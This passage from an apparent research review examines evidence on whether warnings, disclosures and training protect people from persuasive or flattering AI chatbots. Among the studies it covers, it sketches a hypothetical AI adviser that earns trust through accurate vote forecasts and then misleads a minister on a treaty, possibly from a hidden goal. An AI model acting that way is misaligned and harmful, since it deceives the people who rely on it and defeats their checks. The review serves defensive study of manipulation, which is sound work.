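In a further experiment, a record of being helpful benefited the AI more than it benefited human advisers. Students were also poor at working out why an unreliable AI was wrong. Someone had told it to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it had made mistakes.

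The five conversations took place in one session and averaged little more than a minute each in the first experiment, so the "track record" here rests on far less experience than a person would have with an adviser of two years. The participants were undergraduates answering puzzles chosen to be hard. Still, this is the most direct evidence that trust can produce effects people usually attribute to wearing someone down.

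Some studies last for weeks, but they were not designed to answer this question. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published the records of 770 Italians who each had four weekly conversations with one model about climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data and does not report a trend in these ratings, though others could now look for one. Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because the study had no comparison group without AI conversations and the platform encouraged people to challenge the model. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and those who found the AI irritating had probably dropped out.

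In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed news items with an AI that was trying to make them more accurate, in three sessions over a month. Their belief in misinformation fell, but they gained no lasting skill in telling reliable news from unreliable news. People who get this kind of help from an adviser for years may therefore be no better able to notice if the adviser starts to mislead them.

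Trust also appears to matter in marketing to doctors. The review *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* concludes that the personal relationship with the representative remains the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe, even where companies also use digital channels. In *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion*, Mooney, Austad and colleagues (2025) surveyed 291 people in 2011, when they were medical students or junior doctors, and again in 2024. The share who thought that doctors can get useful information from marketing rose from 66.3% to 76.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that marketing threatens trust in medicine rose from 5.6% to 14.5%. Only a third of those contacted replied.

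A minister can quickly check only some of what an AI adviser tells him. If it predicts that a bill will pass by six votes, he knows by the evening whether it was right, but he may never find out whether it was right about what a treaty would do to the balance of power over ten years. An adviser that wanted to mislead him could forecast votes accurately and save its one false argument for the treaty. The evidence from Jones and colleagues suggests that each correct forecast would make that argument harder for him to resist.

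## Warnings about an AI persuader, from campaign chatbot to trusted adviser

The minister's staff could tell him that his AI adviser may be trying to change his mind. A warning takes seconds and, unlike inoculation, needs no rebuttal. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required a mild version, under which companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. In experiments, that kind of notice has made almost no difference to persuasion, but a more specific warning has roughly halved it.

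### How a warning might work

Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that theories of persuasion had ignored what targets know about persuasion. In their model, consumers use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. Isaac and Calder (2025) report in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that the model has since inspired work in advertising and many other fields.

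A traveller who reads that only two rooms are left at this price may hurry to book, but she may look elsewhere if she knows that hotel websites write this to rush people. Thinking about a persuader's motives can also increase trust, as when a waiter recommends the cheaper wine and the customer realizes that he seems to gain little by it. If the model is right, a warning should help mainly when it tells people something new about the persuader's goal or methods.

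*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which people learned, at most 15 minutes ahead, that they would receive a message arguing against their view. In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, the warning reduced persuasion (d = 0.38). In seven studies that allowed the comparison, people who were warned and then received the message still ended up closer to its position than people who received neither (d = 0.21).

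Warnings that announced an attempt to persuade worked about as well as those that gave only the topic and the speaker's position. Their effect depended more on whether people cared about the issue and had a chance to think. Warnings had a large effect on issues with immediate consequences for the listener, such as a new exam that students would soon have to take (d = 0.92), and almost none on more distant issues (d = 0.01). The first figure is rough, because the six experiments behind it ranged from 0.17 to 2.70 and the two largest results came from one research team. The protection disappeared when an unrelated task filled the minutes between the warning and the message. An official presumably cares about his decisions, but he often has other work to do between a warning and the message, which could remove the protection.

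Fransen and colleagues report that a delay after a warning makes it work better, but an earlier synthesis by Benoit, which Wood and Quinn cite, found no such effect in 12 studies. People who had to write down their thoughts after the warning resisted strongly (d = 0.64), so a delay may help only those who use it to think about the issue.

Before the message arrives, a warning can have the opposite effect and move people towards the position they expect to hear. In 20 studies that measured attitudes at that point, the average shift was d = 0.37. It was larger when people expected an expert (d = 0.71) and absent when they expected a peer, though only three studies used a peer. McGuire and a colleague suggested in 1965 that people who expect to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing beforehand. Consistent with this, the shift disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message.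 The studies with experts also tended to concern factual questions and to describe the message as very persuasive, so expertise may not fully explain the larger shift.

A minister who hears in the morning that a brilliant AI system will argue for a treaty at noon may therefore start to favor the treaty before hearing the argument. This does little harm if he then listens to the argument and resists it, but it could matter if the cabinet votes before noon.

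### A campaign chatbot that has to show its instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two kinds of notice on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each person rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot built on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. They gave the chatbot the most effective instructions from the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which were to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing its goal. They also chose issues on which AI had been unusually persuasive in those experiments, so that the notices would have an effect to reduce.

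One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card that carried the EU's official "AI generated" badge and explained that their partner was a chatbot, and a banner repeated this during the conversation. The third group saw the same card with a longer text. This text began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, disclosed that the chatbot was instructed not to mention its goal, and quoted part of its instructions. Participants had to wait ten seconds before they could click past either card.

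People without a notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and people with the AI label moved 13.1. The label failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew that they had talked to an AI. Almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered one. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had found the same for written messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message and attributed it to an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. The messages moved people 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 92% of those who saw one believed it.

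Participants who read the chatbot's purpose and instructions moved only 6.3 points. After statistical adjustment, the disclosure reduced movement by 6.8 points compared with no notice (d = 0.25). This effect is somewhat smaller than the average in the older forewarning studies, but those studies used fixed messages, while this chatbot could answer objections.

These participants also reported more counterarguing, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice (3.4 against 3.0), so they didn't resist by leaving early. Tomaino's experiments had suggested that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, and knowing the AI's purpose may partly reverse this.

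Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after the second attitude rating, so they can't establish that it caused the resistance. People who had just read that a chatbot would try to change their opinion may also have reported less change to look independent. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to hide the goal, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. Everyone had been told that a campaign was behind the chatbot, which made its general purpose fairly obvious, so the order to hide it may have been the most damaging detail.

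The experiment covered a single conversation, and the researchers think the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. Suppose the effect lasted, and a person had one conversation a week and kept 80% of any shift until the next, as in the illustration of repeated persuasion above. If the shifts added up, three conversations with the full disclosure would move that person about 15 points, more than one conversation without it.

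The disclosure was also true, because the researchers had written the instructions. A real campaign could describe its chatbot misleadingly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

### A flattering chatbot that comes with a warning

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophantic AI, meaning AI that flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each described a conflict from their own lives, such as a time when they had excluded someone, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified.

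A banner stayed above the chat for three of the four groups. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as AI. The next added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the conflict, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

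The AI label again had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust slightly (d between 0.11 and 0.18) and made people somewhat less inclined to use the chatbot again. But neither reliably changed how much people felt they were in the right (d = 0.08 and 0.09) or their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give a false sense of protection, because people think less of the system but still follow it.

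The results justify only a weaker version of this conclusion. An effect of 0.11 on trust was statistically significant and an effect of 0.09 on feeling right was not, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. Their results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.20 in how right people felt, so a small benefit is still possible. For making amends, the strongest warning almost certainly had no benefit of that size. Everyone talked to the flattering model, so the experiment also can't show how much influence a warning could have prevented.

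Still, the best estimate is well below the 0.25 that the campaign disclosure achieved, and the contrast needs an explanation.

### Why one warning worked better

The campaign disclosure named the chatbot's goal, while the other warning said only that the chatbot "may" validate people who are wrong. A person who believes she was right to leave her sister off the guest list can accept that warning and see no reason to apply it to herself. Ibrahim and colleagues mention this possibility and connect it with the third-person effect. Their model was instructed to side with every user, and they could have written a banner that said so, which would have been closer to the campaign disclosure. Comparing that banner with the original would be inexpensive.

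The persuaders also argued about different things. A warning leads people to defend the view they already hold. This works against a campaign that attacks that view, but a flatterer supports it, so the same reaction could make the flattery more welcome. In four studies that Wood and Quinn reviewed, warning people that they would receive a message supporting their own view had no significant effect on their attitudes before the message arrived. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result fits this explanation less well, because they found no sign that their disclosure worked differently for people who already supported the policy, even though those people had less of a contrary view to defend.

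The relationship may also matter. People expect a campaign to want something from them, but users of the flattering chatbot had brought it a painful problem. The warnings did not reduce their feeling that it understood and cared for them. If that feeling is the main cause of its influence, lowering users' considered opinion of the chatbot would not remove that cause. Consistent with this, earlier research found that human flattery affected people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere.

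All three explanations could be partly right. The experiments also differed in the model, the outcome and how they displayed the warning, and a card that blocks the screen for ten seconds is harder to ignore than a banner.

The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that telling people an AI's goal is not always enough to protect them. In the group that got a warning and "Sponsored" labels, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got no warning. Chance alone would have produced about 20%, so the AI's influence was about 41 points without the warning and roughly 6 points lower with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps these readers had no reason to resist, since they had no earlier opinion about the books to defend and a sponsored novel can be as enjoyable as any other.

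Warnings about a persuader's methods have done no better. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people political advertisements, some of which matched their personality. In three studies with 432 to 669 participants each, people found the matching advertisements more persuasive, and a pop-up warning about the targeting made no meaningful difference. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot data on participants' heart rate and pupil size. Once participants knew this, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive but moved towards its position as much as before. That study had only 24 participants, and the disclosure always came before the final conversations, so fatigue or practice could have affected the ratings.

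People may use information they know to be false. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed people a fabricated video of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Most participants relied on the video when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including people who had read a warning beforehand and believed the warning. The researchers can't rule out that some participants thought the questions were about the story in the video instead of the real person.

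### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Research on human advisers is a closer parallel to the minister. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins. An adviser who had seen the jar up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. When advisers who were rewarded for high estimates had to disclose that incentive, they suggested even higher figures. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough, and they ended up worse off than estimators who knew nothing about the conflict.

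The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for how much they expected people to discount their advice, or felt free to exaggerate because the other person now knew the risk. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that disclosure also made people feel more pressure to follow an adviser's advice, even though they trusted the adviser less. Refusing would have looked like an accusation of bias, and they knew it would cost the adviser money. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

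A minister has less reason to worry about insulting software, but the pressure returns if he worries about insulting the chief of staff who bought the system and defends it in every meeting. Exaggeration could carry over to AI more directly. An adaptive persuader that detects the minister discounting its advice can argue harder, or give him arguments that do not depend on trusting it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr excluded most of this by design. Their server never received data on which notice a person had seen, so the chatbot could have found out only if someone mentioned it. Their disclosure might work less well against a system that has this information.

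The conditions that reduced the pressure are easy to copy. Someone outside the minister's office could give him the warning without telling the system. He could then decide away from the screen and leave himself a day to reconsider.

### Warmth and weeks of use

If feeling understood makes people harder to warn, it matters how that feeling develops over time. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

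Users of the flattering AI felt more understood than users of the neutral one from the start, and this feeling grew faster among them, even though neither system remembered earlier conversations. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, the people most likely to tell them they were wrong. Other measures, including how certain people felt of their own view, stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. The results make it plausible that a warning would work less well in the third week than on the first day, but they do not test this because no group received a warning.

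A minister who learns to distrust flattery could still fail to notice a persuader that doesn't flatter. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants first read what experts recommended and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and did not refer to the user's background. Adding praise and emojis made it less persuasive, as did tailoring its explanations to the person's job or hobbies, but doing both together restored its persuasiveness.

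In every version, most of the people who had approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. Everyone talked to an assistant, so some of them might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. A lower opinion of the system again did not protect users, since people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often.

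### Warning a minister about an adviser he has used for two years

No published experiment appears to have tested a warning about an AI that had already given someone months of useful advice. In the closest evidence, Jones and colleagues found that an AI was better at talking students out of a right answer after it had given them a few correct answers they could verify. A warning to the minister would have to compete with a much longer record of useful advice.

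If his security office tells him that AI systems can be manipulative, he can agree, as he would about lobbyists, and carry on as before. He may add that this one has been right on 200 votes in parliament. The office should answer that this record is evidence of the system's ability but doesn't show what it would do on the one question where someone wants it to mislead him.

The campaign experiment suggests that he would resist more if the office could tell him, "This system has instructions to win your support for the treaty, and to hide that from you." He would then know which advice to check and in which direction it might be wrong, and could keep using the system to forecast votes. A vaguer warning could make him discount everything it tells him, even when it corrects his mistakes. A warning about a chatbot's political bias has had a similar drawback.

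But the office can give the specific warning only if it knows the system's goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote their chatbot's instructions because they had chosen them. If someone has secretly altered the minister's system, or if it acquired an unwanted goal during training, the written instructions may be harmless. A card that quoted them accurately would describe the system's task as giving balanced advice, and the minister might then trust the system more than if he had seen no card.

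## Trials that train people to resist AI persuasion

A general lesson about language models, unlike the campaign chatbot's disclosure, does not require anyone to know a system's instructions, so the minister could take it before he first opened the system. Researchers have started to test such lessons, with results ranging from a halving of persuasion to what looks like a small loss of judgment.

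### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which the user plays a language model in training. In the pretraining stage, the player picks the most likely continuation of a text, as a model learns to do. In supervised fine-tuning, the player answers questions by imitating sample answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the player sees two acceptable answers and picks the one that a reward model (a program that estimates which answers people prefer) would score higher. A score on the screen improves or worsens with each choice, and short notes explain ideas such as hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods confidently.

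The tutorial also shows players examples of manipulative language, has them generate messages that urge someone to lose weight, and teaches them how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade. It combines role-play like that in Bad News with a forewarning that AI can manipulate people. The control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the role-play from that of the forewarning.

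Each participant then chatted with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o, which tailored their messages to the participant's demographic details. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, a test that OpenAI devised to measure manipulation. The third helped people choose one of five New York hotels and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". Persuasion counted as successful if the participant gave any money or chose a promoted hotel.

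| Test | Participants | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 106 | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Malicious request for money | 76 | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel recommendation | 92 | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 274 | 59.4% | 48.2% |

The overall odds ratio was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96, p = .045). The trained group's odds of being persuaded were 42% lower, but the share of people persuaded was only about a fifth lower. The 11-point gap in the last row is slightly too large, because more of the trained group happened to get the malicious request, which few people paid. Comparing the groups within each test and then averaging the results gives a gap between 9 and 10 points.

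This is weak evidence. None of the three tests showed a significant effect on its own, and the overall effect narrowly missed significance (p = .053) in another of the researchers' statistical models. Testing came right after the training, and participants knew that no real money would change hands. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards.

It is unclear what made the tutorial work, if it did. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group rated theirs, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. It is mildly reassuring that players did not become significantly surer that they could notice or prevent AI influence. Bad News, in contrast, raised its players' confidence.

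Fan and colleagues see signs that players became more discerning as well as more resistant. Among those who paid, trained people gave more than the control group to the charity and less to the malicious chatbot, but only 11 people in each group paid the malicious chatbot. Trained people also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which the researchers consider a good sign because they had classed that chatbot as ethical. By their own count, however, 23% of its sentences used biased information and 15% appealed to scarcity. To measure truthfulness, the researchers asked whether people had enough information to decide. Trained people had spent longer with the chatbot, so their higher rating may reflect only the extra time.

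The tutorial reduced giving to the charity about as much as it reduced payments to the malicious chatbot. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether legitimate or manipulative.

### Shorter lessons

A much shorter text may work as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom read a few sentences before talking to a chatbot. The sentences explained that language models can sound confident and still be wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. GPT-4.1 then argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. People who had read a warning changed their views 48% less than those who had not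 (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), and their trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

The estimate of one half is less certain than that interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the same results in points on a 100-point scale, the warning prevented an average of 2.1 points of change. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 16.3. Dividing 2.1 by 8.4 gives a reduction of about a quarter, though this isn't strictly valid because the two averages weight the topics differently.

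In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for. This reduced their change of view by 3.5 points, hardly more than the 3.2 points for the general text. This counts against the idea that a warning must name the persuader's goal. But both estimates have a margin of more than three points either way, and the AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting position, so its goal may have been obvious within a message or two. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the test again followed immediately.

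Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, had a less encouraging result. They had Estonian students in their last year of school spend about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. A control group read only a general introduction. The 36 students in the analysis then saw eight math puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use it. Half of the solutions were wrong.

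Trained students accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.1% in the control group, and this difference was significant. Over the eight puzzles, the average trained student accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong solutions than the average control student and rejected about 0.7 more correct ones. Trained students were more suspicious and, if anything, less able to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Calculated roughly from the group averages, d′, which measures that ability, was 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it, while c, which rises with the tendency to reject solutions, was −0.51 without it and −0.15 with it.

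The study had only 36 students, so it could easily have missed a useful benefit, and nobody was trying to persuade them. The task also differed from the political experiments, where someone talking to Grok can "succeed" just by keeping their opinion, so general suspicion improves the result. A student who distrusts ChatGPT still has to work out whether a particular solution is wrong, and a text about hallucinations does not help with the mathematics.

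Other studies of AI advice have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Urging them to be sceptical tended to lower their performance.

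### Training against flattery

Flattery is hard to train people against because they enjoy it and rarely object. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people followed 77.0% of the recommendations that came with flattery and flagged only 4.0% of the flattering messages as manipulative. Legislators are considering warning labels for flattering chatbots, but the labels that Ibrahim and colleagues tested did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence.

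*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes inoculation. Students on Komissarov's courses usually begin by accepting whatever an AI produces. They then encounter failures that have consequences for them, such as an invented citation, and learn which outputs to accept, which to check and which to take to a human expert. Komissarov thinks that students who have experienced an AI's empty praise will resist it better than those who have only heard about it.

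The experiment with the fake stockbroker gives this some support, but Komissarov's evidence is informal observations in class, and he describes the idea as untested. He also compares telling students about AI errors to McGuire's supportive defense. The comparison seems wrong, because that defense gives people reasons for what they already believe. Telling people that an AI may mislead them is a forewarning, and the political experiments suggest that a forewarning can help.

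*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) used simulations to study how much it could help users, at best, to know that a chatbot may be flattering them. The simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability. She doesn't know how often the chatbot flatters her, so she has to work out from its answers both whether her belief is true and how far she can trust the chatbot. Knowing about the possible flattery was "not a complete cure", and some simulated users still became convinced of something false.

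The informed user found frequent flattery the easiest to detect, because the chatbot's answers kept following her messages. A minister could check for this by presenting the opposite view to his AI adviser in a separate conversation. If it praises both views, it may be responding to what he seems to believe rather than to the merits of each view. The check won't catch a persuader that argues consistently for one side.

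### Why people argue less with an AI

Inoculation gives people objections, but they also have to want to use them. Tomaino and Jung found that people argue back less when they think their partner is an AI, whose position they assume is fixed. They wrote "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino adds that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they get little reward from arguing with an opponent who seems impossible to persuade. Arguing normally strengthens people's beliefs by making them retrieve reasons for them, and people who just listen lose that protection.

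People argued more when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. Both changes reduced the AI's advantage over a supposed human. The advantage disappeared when people read a one-way message. That fits the explanation that the advantage comes from people arguing less with an AI, since nobody can argue with a one-way message, whoever wrote it. It doesn't mean that one-way messages are safer, because the researchers only compared messages attributed to an AI with messages attributed to a human.

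Older inoculation research didn't address whether people think replying is worthwhile, because McGuire's students faced an essay, which couldn't respond to them. An official may have three good rebuttals ready but not use them because arguing with software seems pointless. No published trial appears to have combined prepared rebuttals with an instruction to try to persuade the AI, although this would be easy to add. Telling officials that the AI can be persuaded is riskier, because it may be false. A system with a hidden goal could concede a point today and argue it again next week.

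Arguing also has drawbacks. An adaptive persuader learns from each objection what it needs to answer. A flattering system might give in at once without seriously testing the official's view, leaving him more confident in it. He could avoid both problems by writing down his objections privately before he replies, which seemed to help people in the older forewarning studies.

### Help during the conversation

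An alert can appear during a manipulative conversation, whereas people have to remember training until they need it. In *AI Watchdog*, a second AI model read each exchange between the participant and a manipulative chatbot. When it detected one of five tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand, a cartoon dog barked and a message prompted the participant to think again. The study compared two versions of this alert with two versions of a briefing given beforehand, and each group had 30 people.

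| Help | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics | 60.0% |
| Briefing, then writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alert was significantly better than no help. For example, 50% of people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of people who got this alert. But the alert did not differ significantly from the briefings, so the study does not show that help during the conversation works better than training. People who wrote a manipulative message in addition to getting the briefing, the exercise most like Bad News and LLMimic, did not do visibly better than people who got only the briefing.

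The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best because it forces people to stop and think. It may have annoyed them instead, though the difference between the two alerts could also be chance. Neither alert made people better at spotting manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged a message. Perhaps the barking made participants reluctant to follow the chatbot's suggestions in general. The study can't rule this out because it measured compliance only with the manipulative recommendations.

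The manipulation was also easy to detect, because the chatbot used the same five tactics that the detector was looking for, at planned points in the conversation. Even so, in the group with the dismissible alert, the detector raised about four alarms over 28 messages where the script called for no manipulation. Such a detector would find very little to flag in messages from the adviser that listed only the central bank's real mistakes in an even tone.

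Another option is to check the claim itself. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. Each of the 477 participants asked one question of a chatbot presented as a health assistant, which gave false answers, including one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found the false claims more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had a button for checking the answer, some had to press the button before continuing, and the rest had no help.

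Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. The icon alone was not enough, and neither was offering the button, because only about half of the people given the choice pressed it. Those who did may have been more sceptical from the start, which would exaggerate the benefit of an optional button. Requiring everyone to press it avoids that problem but would be tiresome in a long conversation. The check also needs a reliable source outside the chatbot. Medical evidence can serve for the claim about ginger, but there is no equivalent source for a forecast about a treaty.

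### What a convincing trial would add

The evidence that LLMimic, the dismissible alert and the Penn State button work comes from one experiment each. One team ran both experiments on the short political warning, and another team's test of the campaign disclosure gives the warning some independent support. Tomaino and Jung ran several experiments, but other researchers still need to repeat them.

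A better trial would be larger. If training reduces the share of people persuaded from 59% to 50%, roughly what LLMimic seems to have achieved, a trial needs about 480 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. LLMimic had 34 to 54 people per group in each of its three tests.

With that many people, researchers could compare LLMimic with the short warning and with a lesson of equal length that never mentions persuasion. If the warning worked as well, the 15-minute exercise of playing a language model would be unnecessary. In half of the conversations, the AI should argue for the option that the evidence supports, so that people who simply distrust whatever it says don't count as successes. Participants should risk real money, and some should take their first test a month after the training, because an immediate test can itself help people retain the lesson.

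Trials should also use a current model as the persuader and include what the participants have learned in its instructions. In the LLMimic trial, the chatbots had the same instructions whether or not a participant had taken the tutorial. A real persuader could first agree that AI systems often flatter people and leave things out, and then promise to give only the facts.

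## When resistance also blocks accurate corrections

In most trials of training against AI persuasion, the AI was no more likely to be right than the participant, so researchers counted anyone who kept their opinion as a success. Keeping an opinion looks worse when the AI is right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct Americans' mistaken beliefs about economics, after telling some of them that the chatbot was biased against their party. Those given the strongest warning changed their minds 28% less.

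### A bias warning before a correction

The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026, and the analysis covers 2,144 people. Participants first chose between two opposing statements on each of six topics and rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. One statement in each pair was a view most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. Of the people first recruited, 93% held at least one of these views. Each participant then discussed one of their misconceptions with GPT-4.1 over three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade the person of the economists' consensus and to remain truthful.

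Before the conversation, each person saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- a blank screen
- a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as final authorities
- a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the other party, so that Republicans read about left-leaning data and Democrats about right-leaning data
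- the same warning with details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump)

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the shorter party warning and 0.86 after the longer one. After the blank screen, 34.4% of people gave up their misconception entirely, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning. The general caution made almost no difference. The short AI literacy text that reduced political persuasion may have worked better because it told people that someone could have prompted the model to persuade them, whereas the general caution mentioned only possible bias.

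The 28% figure may be too low, because some people would have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If this drift accounted for 0.30 of the 1.20 points, the chatbot's effect was 0.90 points, and the warning removed 0.34 of that, or 38%.

To examine how people argued, DiGiuseppe and Robison also had another language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and which was more dismissive, with about 30 comparisons for each transcript. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but they were not significantly more dismissive. Most resistance training tries to produce this kind of counterarguing, and here it helped people keep a mistaken belief.

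The warning did not have to be accurate to have this effect. Its details about Altman were true and its photographs genuine, but Republicans and Democrats talked to the same model, and its training data cannot lean against both parties. Neither version of the warning gave any reason to doubt what economists think about rent control. Still, the effect did not differ significantly between the parties, and it appeared whether or not the misconception fitted the person's own party line.

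If the chatbot had been arguing for the misconceptions, a 28% reduction would have looked like a successful defense. The researchers did not test that version, so the warning might block false arguments more effectively than true ones. A few of the "misconceptions" are also debatable. One is that the federal government should cut spending in hard times as a household does. This is partly a value judgment, so someone who kept that view was not necessarily mistaken.

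### What a blocked correction can cost

Corrections by AI can be valuable. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Few of inoculation's protective effects have lasted that long. If a bias warning weakened this correction as much as it weakened the economics lesson, belief would fall by about 14% instead of 20%.

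Such warnings are easy for a politician to make. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has often called AI "woke" and that Elon Musk has complained of its left-wing bias, while prominent Democrats have said that it reproduces the biases of the people whose text it learned from. Several studies support some of this criticism, finding that language models lean left on American political questions. But a politician whose claims a chatbot keeps contradicting has a reason to accuse it of bias whether or not the accusation is true. In the experiment, the longer warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = 0.20) and less supportive of politicians using it to gather information on policy (d = 0.24).

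In a 2026 preprint, Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories, so people cannot solve the problem by deciding to trust AI on the subject. Someone who always yields to the model will be right in the first study but wrong in the second, and never yielding reverses those results.

### Scepticism about true claims

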